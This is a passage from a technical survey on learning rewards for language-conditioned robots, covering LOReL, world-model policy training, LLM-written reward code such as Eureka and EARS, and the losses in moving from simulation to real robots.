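In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used a world model to carry out instructions on a real robot arm. Their method, LOReL, combines a learned reward, a video predictor and a planner. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, which don't have to be demonstrations. In the simulated experiment, an arm moved at random over a table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs for 50,000 episodes of 20 steps each. A program then described what had changed, such as "turn the faucet right",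 or wrote "do nothing" if nothing had changed.

IRL could not use such data, because it interprets behaviour as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, and a randomly moving arm wants nothing. LOReL assumes only that the description is true of the episode. Its reward is a classifier $R_\theta(s_0, s, \ell)$, which looks at the first image $s_0$, a later image $s$ and the instruction $\ell$, and estimates the probability that the change between the images fulfils the instruction. Training minimises

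$$
-\log R_\theta(s_0,s_T,\ell)\;-\;\log\bigl(1-R_\theta(s_0',s_T',\ell')\bigr) ,
$$

where the first term uses the first and last images of an episode with its own description, and the second uses a mismatched example.

Some mismatched examples pair an instruction with images from a different episode. Others show the right episode backwards, so a drawer that opened in the recording appears to close. This means the classifier can't succeed just by checking whether the images show a drawer. A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, converts the instruction into numbers and stays fixed during training.

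LOReL can fit this reward without the dynamics and needs them only when the robot acts. A separate network learns to predict the next image from the current image and action. It trains on all the recordings but uses no language, so the same network works for every instruction.

To carry out "open drawer", the planner searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly samples actions and concentrates on the most promising ones:

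1. The planner draws 200 random sequences of 20 actions.
2. The video predictor generates the images that would follow each sequence, and the classifier scores the last one against the instruction.
3. The planner keeps the best 20 sequences and draws 200 new ones that resemble them.
4. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence.

This search requires predicting about 12,000 images, regardless of how many arrangements of the table are possible. Unlike LC-RL's exact planner, it returns only one good plan and no visit frequencies.

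### What LOReL achieved

On six simulated tasks, LOReL succeeded 56% of the time. A policy that copied the recorded actions scored more than 25 percentage points lower, as expected when those actions are random. Nair and colleagues also tried giving the planner a picture of the goal instead of an instruction. When the planner compared images pixel by pixel, it did about as well as random actions, because it chose actions to match the arm's position in the picture and ignored the drawer.

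The pretrained language model helped LOReL with wording that the training data didn't contain. The table gives success rates with this model and with a language network trained from scratch on the robot data.

| Wording of the instruction | Pretrained language model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
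| Volunteers' own rephrasings | 46% | 21% |

Nine volunteers rephrased the instructions, writing "Spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left", for example. LOReL's score was only ten points lower on these rephrasings, although a program had written all of its training instructions.

For the real robot, Nair and colleagues reused 3,000 recordings of an arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. The recordings came from another project, in which the arm was learning by trial and error, so many showed it achieving nothing. Crowd workers described each recording twice. The researchers then removed the recordings in which the workers saw no task or couldn't tell what was happening, which left 1,600.

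The arm planned only five actions at a time and replanned after observing the actual result. In ten trials per task, it opened the left drawer nine times, reached the cabinet eight times, reached a marker seven times, moved a stapler five times and opened the right drawer four times, an overall success rate of 66%. The drawers started slightly open, and the success criteria were lenient. Pulling a drawer out by an inch counted as opening it, and any movement of the stapler counted as moving it.

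Without the reversed examples, the average fell to 36%. The two reaching tasks were unaffected, but the robot opened the left drawer only three times and never opened the right drawer or moved the stapler. A classifier trained without reversed examples apparently learned to reward the robot for being near the object named in the instruction.

LOReL can't express an instruction such as "close the drawer slowly", because its reward depends only on two images, not on what happens between them. Nair and colleagues suggest training the reward on whole video clips. The planner would then depend on all the predicted images, not just the last one.

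### Practising in predicted videos

LOReL searches for new actions every time it receives a command. Recent systems instead use a world model to train a policy, which can then act immediately. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. It is first trained to copy demonstrations and is then trained further in the world model. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those images. One attempt at a task, whether in the real world or in the world model, is called a *rollout*.

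Three systems have used learned world models to train policies for real robots. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy entirely on imagined rollouts. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built the reward into the world model and retrained that model after the policy improved. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used imagined rollouts as extra examples for the policy to copy.

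| | WMPO | World-VLA-Loop | VLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A separate video classifier | An extra output of the world model | A fine-tuned vision-language model |
| Real data | 200 demonstrations and 128 attempts by the robot | 80–100 successes and near misses per task, then further attempts | 25 demonstrations per kind of task, then two rounds of 50 attempts |
| Success on real tasks | Fitting a square onto a stick: 53% to 70% | Placing a cup: 13.3% to 50.0%; pushing a cube: 26.7% to 53.3% | Five kinds of task: up 39.2 percentage points |

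**WMPO.** Zhu and colleagues first trained the world model on Open X-Embodiment, where it learned how robots and objects move. Since that collection contains few failures, they then had the robot attempt the task with a policy learned by imitation and fine-tuned the model on the results. During practice, the policy chooses eight actions at a time and the model generates the next eight frames. A classifier trained on real attempts then examines short clips of the finished video and counts the attempt as a success if any clip looks like the end of a successful attempt.

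The policy learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several rollouts from the same starting image. If rollout $i$ receives the reward $R_i$, either 1 or 0, its actions get the weight

$$
\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} .
$$

When two out of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful rollouts more probable. If all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, and the program discards the group. On a real robot, someone would have to restore exactly the same scene before each attempt, whereas the world model can start from the same image any number of times.

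Zhu and colleagues also ran four tasks in a hand-built simulator that stood in for the real environment. The copied policy succeeded 33.6% of the time. WMPO raised this to 47.1% with 128 attempts outside the world model and to 57.6% with 1,280. GRPO without a world model reached only 33.2% and 37.1% with the same numbers of attempts. The WMPO policy also learned to recover from a collision by lifting the square, realigning it and trying again, which was never shown in the demonstrations. The real-robot result is less certain because it compares only 16 successes in 30 trials (53%) with 21 in 30 (70%).

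**World-VLA-Loop.** Liu and colleagues noticed that existing world models often show a robot grasping an object when its actual movements would just miss. They therefore collected near misses as well as successes, beginning with 35,000 simulated recordings of 23 tasks. Their model predicts the reward $\hat r_t$ along with the video, and training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2 ,
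$$

where $r_t$ records whether the robot had really succeeded and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the reward.

Both changes made the videos more accurate. For the real robot, the last predicted frames showed the correct outcome in 90% of test cases. This fell to 54% without the near misses and to 80% without the reward output. Training the model to distinguish success from failure seems to make it more sensitive to the small differences in position that determine the outcome.

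After one round of practice in the model, the real robot placed the cup in 36.7% of trials and pushed the cube correctly in 40.0%. Liu and colleagues then ran the improved policy on the real robot, added recordings of those attempts to the data and retrained the model. A second round of practice raised the rates to 50.0% and 53.3%. This round started from the original copied policy, so the further gain probably came from the better model rather than longer practice.

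**VLAW.** Guo and colleagues chose tasks that involve a lot of contact or soft materials, such as opening a book, scooping up peanuts and erasing a whiteboard with a tissue. In each round, the robot makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and somebody records whether each one succeeded. The researchers fine-tune the world model on these attempts, then use it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. A vision-language model judges whether each imagined attempt completed the instruction, and accepts it only if the probability of a "yes" answer exceeds a threshold. The policy learns to copy only the accepted attempts and the real successes.

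Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points of the 39.2-point improvement to the imagined attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying the robot's own real successes, which doesn't require a world model.

### How prediction errors accumulate

The result of an imagined attempt often depends on one detail, such as whether the gripper's fingers are on both sides of a cup's handle. If each predicted step independently keeps this detail right with probability 0.99, it is still right after $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$.

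| Predicted steps | Rollouts that keep the detail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

LOReL's real robot observed its environment again after five steps, so it stayed near the top of this table. A policy that practises a whole task inside the learned model gets no new observations to correct the model's predictions.

In a real model, one error can lead to others because the model generates each new image from its own earlier ones. If the cup has already drifted slightly out of the gripper, the next prediction starts from a situation that may be physically impossible. Zhu and colleagues add some noise to the input frames during training so that their model learns to continue from imperfect images. They report videos of hundreds of frames without a noticeable loss of quality, though a sharp video can still show the wrong outcome.

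Models can also reduce the number of steps by predicting many frames at once. Liu and colleagues' model generates 24 frames per pass, so a typical simulated task of about 220 frames takes ten passes. Its videos showed the right outcome in 89% of test cases across six such tasks. If the errors were independent, each pass would be about 98.8% accurate. For tasks of 300 to 400 frames, the videos became too blurred to train on, and Liu and colleagues left those tasks for future work.

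Prediction errors also tend to be optimistic, because most recordings show robots succeeding. Guo and colleagues tested this with 50 short clips in which the robot touched an object, 30 of them successes and 20 failures. They replayed the robot's recorded actions in the world model and compared the predicted outcome with the real one.

| World model fine-tuned on | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
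|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

This difference matters a great deal when a policy is trained to copy whatever looks successful. Suppose that 40% of a policy's attempts would really succeed and that the error rates for these clips apply to whole attempts. Of 500 imagined attempts, the model trained only on demonstrations would show about 187 real successes and 165 false ones, so 47% of the examples to be copied would be attempts that really fail. With the other model, that share would be 8%.

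### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner or learning algorithm searches for actions that the model predicts will succeed, so it also finds actions for which that prediction is wrong. Suppose a planner uses the model to test 200 action sequences, two of which would really open a drawer. If the model wrongly predicts success for 2% of the others, or about four, the planner has to choose among six sequences that look equally good. Its choice fails two times out of three, even though the model is right about 98% of the sequences. Testing more sequences doesn't help, because it produces more false successes along with the real ones.

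Training a policy can make this worse, because the policy learns to repeat false successes, just as it learns to repeat behaviour that a reward model scores too highly.

This happened in Liu and colleagues' cube-pushing task. The copied policy tended to push crookedly. After the first round of practice it did so less, but it began moving the gripper in front of the cube, which earned reward only because the model predicted the result badly. When the real robot made the same movement, the recordings showed the actual result. After the researchers retrained the model with such recordings included, the next policy positioned the gripper more precisely.

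A more accurate reward model would not have solved this problem. Zhu and colleagues' classifier distinguishes success from failure with an F1 score above 0.95. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the square will slide onto the stick, the predicted video shows a success, and labeling it as one is correct. The error is in the predicted dynamics, and only evidence from the real environment can reveal it.

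*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a general problem with training in a learned model. Each policy update changes which states the agent visits, moving it towards situations for which the model has little training data. The model's predictions are less reliable there, and the next update relies on them. The paper's method, DWELL, therefore alternates between acting in the environment, correcting the model with the results, and training the agent on the model's predictions.

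DWELL predicts a compact numerical summary of the next state instead of an image, which takes less computation. It also trains its reward on states predicted several steps ahead, so the reward learns from the same kind of imperfect input it will receive during practice. Li and colleagues tested it only in simulated environments. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, DWELL succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 29% for the better of two methods without a world model. On navigation from first-person images, it reached 39%, while GRPO without a world model reached 73%.

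Returning to the real environment limits how much work a world model can save. VLAW's five kinds of task required 500 real attempts over two rounds, and somebody had to reset the scene after each attempt. Each correction also improves the model mainly in situations the current policy reaches. This is enough to improve that policy, but it doesn't give the model the dynamics of places the robot has never tried to go.

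### Inferring a language reward with a learned model

All of these systems use the world model to find behaviour for a reward that they learned from descriptions or labels of success. Fu and colleagues instead needed the dynamics to predict how an agent with a half-trained reward would behave. In principle, a learner could make this prediction with a world model, by simulating the agent inside it and counting the agent's visits to estimate the frequencies $\rho_\theta$. Nobody would have to write down the dynamics or run a half-trained robot in a real kitchen.

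*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) does this without language. It learns a model of the environment from recordings, then chooses the reward that would make an agent acting in that model most likely to produce the demonstrations. The method penalizes the agent for entering situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. On simulated control tasks, it outperformed earlier IRL and imitation methods that also learned only from recordings.

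The penalty is there because errors in the model can cause errors in the reward. For example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot can take a mug through a closed cabinet door. The demonstrator always opens the door first, which looks unnecessary under this model, so the learner may conclude that the demonstrator values opening doors. Wrong dynamics distorted the inferred reward in the corridor example in a similar way. If the imaginary agent avoids uncertain situations, such false shortcuts have less influence on the reward.

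A brief search found no system that uses a learned model in this way to fit a language-conditioned reward, though one may exist. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow instructions, discusses LC-RL and the 2015 system with hand-designed templates as examples of IRL from language. It notes that such methods often need many demonstrations.

The closest case is LUMOS, a method that Nematollahi, DeMoss and colleagues (2025), in *LUMOS*, used to train a language-conditioned policy for a real robot entirely in a learned world model. The model learned from recordings of people steering the robot freely, and fewer than 1% of the recordings had a description in words. During practice, the policy tries to reproduce a recorded trajectory. Its reward at each step compares the model's numerical summary of the recorded state, $s^E_t$, with that of the imagined state, $s^\pi_t$:

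$$
r_t = \frac{s^E_t \cdot s^\pi_t}{\max\bigl(\lVert s^E_t\rVert,\ \lVert s^\pi_t\rVert\bigr)^2} .
$$

LUMOS computes its reward by comparing an attempt with a recording. The reward is 1 if the two are identical and lower the more they differ. Nematollahi and colleagues fixed this formula in advance, and it doesn't use the instruction, which goes only to the policy. Because the formula needs a recording, it can't score an attempt at a new command in an unfamiliar house. LUMOS therefore learns to imitate, but it doesn't learn to turn an instruction into a reward.

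The computation required may partly explain why this combination is rare. In World-VLA-Loop, a full course of practice on one task took 25 to 35 hours and included 20 to 40 policy updates. At 25 hours per task, a single pass through LC-RL's 1,004 training tasks would take almost three years on the same hardware. If the learner made only one policy update per correction, similar to the few made in guided cost learning, a pass would still take about six weeks, and training would need many passes. A smaller model that predicts summaries instead of video would be faster.

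Researchers also have less reason to try this, because judging success directly is simpler and has worked on real robots. IRL would still be most useful for instructions about manner, such as "close the drawer slowly".

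## Rewards written as code, and the simulators they depend on

A programmer could turn "close the drawer slowly" into a reward without any demonstrations. One term would rise as the drawer closes, and another would subtract points when it moves too fast. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write such code. The reward then comes from the instruction and the model's general knowledge, not from recorded behaviour, so it requires neither IRL nor a normalising sum. However, the code needs numbers such as the drawer's position, and researchers have to test whether the reward produces the intended behaviour. They have mostly relied on a physics simulator to supply the numbers and run the tests.

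### Code for "open the drawer"

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. For the instruction "Open the drawer", these two lines of its code defined the reward:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
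```

The first line rewards the robot for bringing its palm close to the handle, and the second for moving the drawer towards 1, which means fully open. With the system's default weights, they amount to

$$
R = -5\,\lVert p_{\text{palm}} - p_{\text{handle}} \rVert^2 - 10\,(q-1)^2 ,
$$

where each $p$ is a position in metres and $q$ is the fraction by which the drawer is open. If the drawer is closed and the palm is 30 centimetres from the handle, the reward is −10.45. Reaching the handle raises it to −10, pulling the drawer halfway out raises it to −2.5, and opening it fully raises it to 0.

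Without the first line, the reward would not change until the drawer moved, so the robot would get no reward for approaching the handle. GPT-4 often left this line out when it wrote code directly from the instruction, so Yu and colleagues split the work into two steps. GPT-4 first describes the motion by filling in a template, which includes a sentence about where the palm should go, and then translates the description into code.

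The code relies on three state variables: the position of the palm, the position of the handle and how far the drawer is open. A simulator stores these values, but a camera doesn't measure them directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that rewards written as code require a symbolic representation of the environment. LC-RL had largely avoided this requirement by learning its reward from labelled images.

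For the arm, GPT-4 could use only the nine names and four kinds of reward term that the researchers had listed in the prompt. This list resembles the designer's templates of 2015, although GPT-4 can interpret far more varied wording. None of the four terms concerned speed, so an instruction containing "slowly" would have required a new term. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list makes the system more stable but less flexible.

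### Planning inside a physics engine

In Language to Rewards, the controller turns the finished code into motion by planning in MuJoCo, a physics engine. At every control step, it searches for a sequence of actions that earns a high reward in simulation, sends the sequence to the robot, and plans again from the new state. LOReL planned in a similar way but used a learned video predictor, whereas engineers programmed MuJoCo's physics.

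This reverses LC-RL's requirement: GPT-4 can write the reward without simulating anything, but the controller needs a simulator whenever the robot acts.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, with ten versions of the code per task and 50 attempts per version. It reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills such as closing the hand. When the reward was right, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks, but it was less reliable on tasks that required precision, such as standing a banana upright.

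The team also demonstrated pushing and grasping on a real arm. The planner needed the objects' positions, so an object detector located them in the camera image and a program fitted a box around each one. The planner tended to find movements too fast and dexterous for real hardware, so the researchers added a term that penalised high gripper and joint speeds, discouraged sudden movements of the object, and favoured opening the gripper when it was far from the object and closing it when near.

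### Eureka: a policy for every candidate reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed the fixed list of reward terms. Their system gives GPT-4 the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, and GPT-4 writes any function of those variables. The first attempt may contain a bug or reward the wrong behaviour, so the system improves it in a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards.
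2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in the simulator for each candidate that runs.
3. A *fitness function* $F$ scores each policy on the task itself, for example by how often it succeeds.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, together with a record of how its individual terms and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates.

Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. This makes 400 candidate rewards, almost all of which require training a policy if the code runs. The aim is to find the reward $R$ that maximises

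$$
F\bigl(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\bigr) ,
$$

where $M$ is the environment without a reward and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$ in that environment.

The environment $M$ includes the transition function, so every evaluation of a reward depends on the dynamics. Like LC-RL, Eureka has to find out what behaviour a reward produces before each revision, but it checks whether that behaviour accomplishes the task instead of comparing it with demonstrations.

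This loop is practical for Eureka because its simulator, IsaacGym, runs on graphics processors and can speed up policy learning by up to a thousand times. The learner needs simulated outcomes, but not a table of transition probabilities or a list of states. Eureka therefore relaxes the "tractable" condition much more than the "known" one. It can work with a hand that has many joints, but only if somebody has built a simulator of it.

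Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or exceeded those written by human experts on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. On the nine tasks, the average score was 28.6% lower when GPT-4 saw the fitness score but not the record of individual reward terms. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, after the hand had practised turning the pen to random positions.

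The comparison with human experts is somewhat uneven. Eureka searched for rewards using the same fitness function that determined the final score, whereas the experts' rewards were already fixed. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to work with the experts' rewards.

Somebody also has to supply the fitness function. This is easy for a drawer task, but for Bahdanau and colleagues' "L-like shape" the function would be the awkward program they wanted to avoid writing. A person can instead watch the policies and describe what is wrong. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run this way. It ran a little more slowly than with the original Eureka policy, but most of 20 volunteers preferred its gait.

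A language model can also write the check. *AnyTask* (2025) describes a system that generates both robot tasks and the policies that collect data for them. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), AnyTask's language model writes a success check, a reward, a function that resets the scene and a scripted policy for each task. This saves labour, but a model that misunderstands an instruction could write a wrong reward and then a check that approves the result. *MimicAgent* (2026) avoids searching for rewards, citing the repeated policy training and hand-crafted evaluation criteria that the search requires. It instead generates a reference movement for a four-legged robot, which still learns to imitate it in simulation.

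### EARS: comparing imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method for designing rewards without sampling the environment. It is for tasks in which trying out policies is slow, expensive or dangerous, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic.

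EARS begins with a structured conversation between two instances of the language model Gemini 3, one in the role of a stakeholder and the other in that of a facilitator. From a description of the task and of what the environment measures, they produce a small set of *features*, written as Python functions. For the pandemic, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the severity of restrictions. The model also guesses the range of each feature's total over a whole run. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

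$$
\hat r(s,a,s') = w^{\mathsf T}\phi(s,a,s') ,
$$

so the total reward of a run is $w^{\mathsf T}\Phi$, where $\Phi$ contains the features' totals.

To learn the weights $w$, EARS needs only comparisons between pairs of totals, which it draws at random from the guessed ranges. Some combinations may be physically impossible, but a judge can still decide which outcome would be better.

Suppose one imagined run has 2 units of illness and 100 units of restriction, and another has 5 and 40. If the judge prefers the first, then 3 units of illness are worse than 60 units of restriction, so one unit of illness is worse than 20 units of restriction. If the judge also prefers a run with 3 units of illness and 50 of restriction to one with 2 and 100, then one unit of illness is less bad than 50 units of restriction. These two answers narrow the ratio to between 20 and 50, without any information about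 how restrictions affect the spread of disease.

Unlike IRL in the corridor example, EARS asks about outcomes instead of interpreting actions, so the reliability of the actions doesn't matter.

If the judge's answers are consistent, each one rules out some sets of weights. To get the most informative answer, the program draws many imagined runs and picks the pair on which the remaining sets of weights disagree most. The two runs differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. In the version without a human judge, Gemini 3 reads a written objective and compares each pair three times, and the program uses the majority answer.

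### Where EARS did better, and where it did not

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three simulated environments: pandemic lockdowns (192 steps per run), insulin doses for a patient with diabetes (5,760 steps), and self-driving cars in highway traffic (300 steps). Each environment has two different true rewards, the objectives that EARS should recover.

The researchers scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite order. They compared EARS with *direct prompting*, in which the language model writes the whole reward from the same written objective. A "realistic" description imitates what a careful person might write, while a "detailed" one is written by a language model given the code of the true reward. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

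| Objective | Realistic, direct prompting | Realistic, EARS | Detailed, direct prompting | Detailed, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: limit illness, restrictions and policy changes | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: minimise cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: balance speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
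| Traffic: maximise average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The largest gain was on the first insulin objective. A more detailed description didn't help direct prompting there, which suggests that the difficulty was writing a suitable formula rather than a lack of information. The remaining objective adds a penalty to the pandemic reward for tightening restrictions when few people are infected. Neither method scored above 0.45 on it with the realistic description. With the detailed one, EARS reached 0.32 and outperformed direct prompting.

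Traffic was the exception. With the realistic description of the first traffic objective, EARS produced a ranking almost unrelated to the true one, and direct prompting did somewhat better. With the detailed description, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart, given EARS's standard error of 0.20. The second traffic objective left little room for improvement, because a language model can write "average speed" in one line of code.

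Most of EARS's advantage depends on the designed features. In a separate test that used the true reward to label 2,000 comparisons for each insulin objective, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71. When the program generated values for the raw observations instead of these features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Many raw observations are irrelevant to the objective, so the program wasted comparisons on them.

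This test also has a weakness. The true reward can't score imagined totals directly, so the researchers translated it into the designed features, fitting the translation to the same 500 runs they later used for evaluation. The results in the table don't depend on this translation, but their written descriptions also derive from the true rewards, and no human stakeholder took part.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these environments takes a lot of computation. A reward that ranks 500 existing runs well can still produce bad behaviour when an agent is trained to maximize it, as the experiments with progress models showed. EARS can design a reward without access to the dynamics, but a user still needs a simulator or the real environment to train a policy on it.

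### Training for more than one version of physics

A policy trained in a simulator is only useful for a real robot if it also works outside the simulator. Eureka had treated performance in the simulator as the goal. According to *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), policies can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting the robot's motors, so the search tends to favour rewards that don't penalise excessive force. DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for reward terms that encourage stable and smooth movement.

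It then trains the policy under many versions of the physics, a technique called *domain randomisation*. To choose these versions, the system takes a policy trained with the new reward, changes one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still works. The language model then decides which parameters to vary and selects ranges within these limits, and the system trains new policies on the varied simulations with reinforcement learning. The designers no longer need to know the exact friction of a real floor if the policy has learned to handle similar values.

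A real four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther with DrEureka's policies than with policies trained using a human-designed reward and human-designed ranges of simulated physics. With DrEureka's best policy, a robot hand rotated a cube nearly 300% more in the same time than with the human-designed one. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a real yoga ball for minutes. Choosing the final policy still required real trials, because each policy had trained on a different range of physics and their simulated scores were not comparable.

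### What is lost on real robots

Recent work gives a clearer picture of the losses, although much of it concerns programs or policies that control the robot directly rather than rewards written as code. *RESET* (2026) used an automated process to improve control programs in simulation, then ran them unchanged on four real robots. *Agentic RSR* (2026) moved policies written by an AI agent from simulation to a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared several robot policies, including the general-purpose learned policy GR00T N1.7, in both settings.

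| Source | Robot or task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESET | Two-armed Franka, 8 tasks | 96% | 95% |
| RESET | ARX LIFT2, 8 tasks | 80% | 76% |
| RESET | Unitree G1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 84% | 33% |
| Agentic RSR | 18 tasks | 56% | 44% |
| SO-101 Bench | GR00T N1.7, putting one object in a bin | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The Franka arms lost almost none of their successes, while the humanoid lost more than half. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Simulated and real attempts had different outcomes in 67 matched pairs, and the simulated attempt succeeded in 57 of them. Much of the trouble with the bin came from simulating it as far too heavy. The real plastic bin was so light that the robot easily knocked it out of place.

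Contact between objects is another common source of simulation error. *HuGo* (2026) used language models to write control code for a humanoid and tested it on two real tasks. The best programs succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of trials, close to their simulated rates, but the success rates of other programs dropped more. On the box-lifting task, the box slipped from the robot's grip more often than in simulation, and the real robot followed small velocity commands less reliably.

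Practice in simulation can be valuable despite such errors. In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model's plan for putting away a box failed in every real attempt because the arm hit a cupboard, but a policy that had used such plans to guide its exploration in simulation succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) found that a simulator whose physics vary widely can be harder than reality for some policies. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), practice in a learned world model transferred better to a real robot than practice in a hand-built simulator on every task except closing a drawer.

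When a policy fails on a real robot, the reward, the simulated physics or the learning algorithm may be responsible. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested the reward separately. People steered a real robot through successful and failed attempts at tasks such as picking up a cube, and rewards written by a language model scored the recordings. When the paper's method guided the language model, the rewards scored the successful attempt above the failed one in about 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% without the method. The researchers did not train a policy for the real robot because they wanted to keep errors in the simulated dynamics out of the test.
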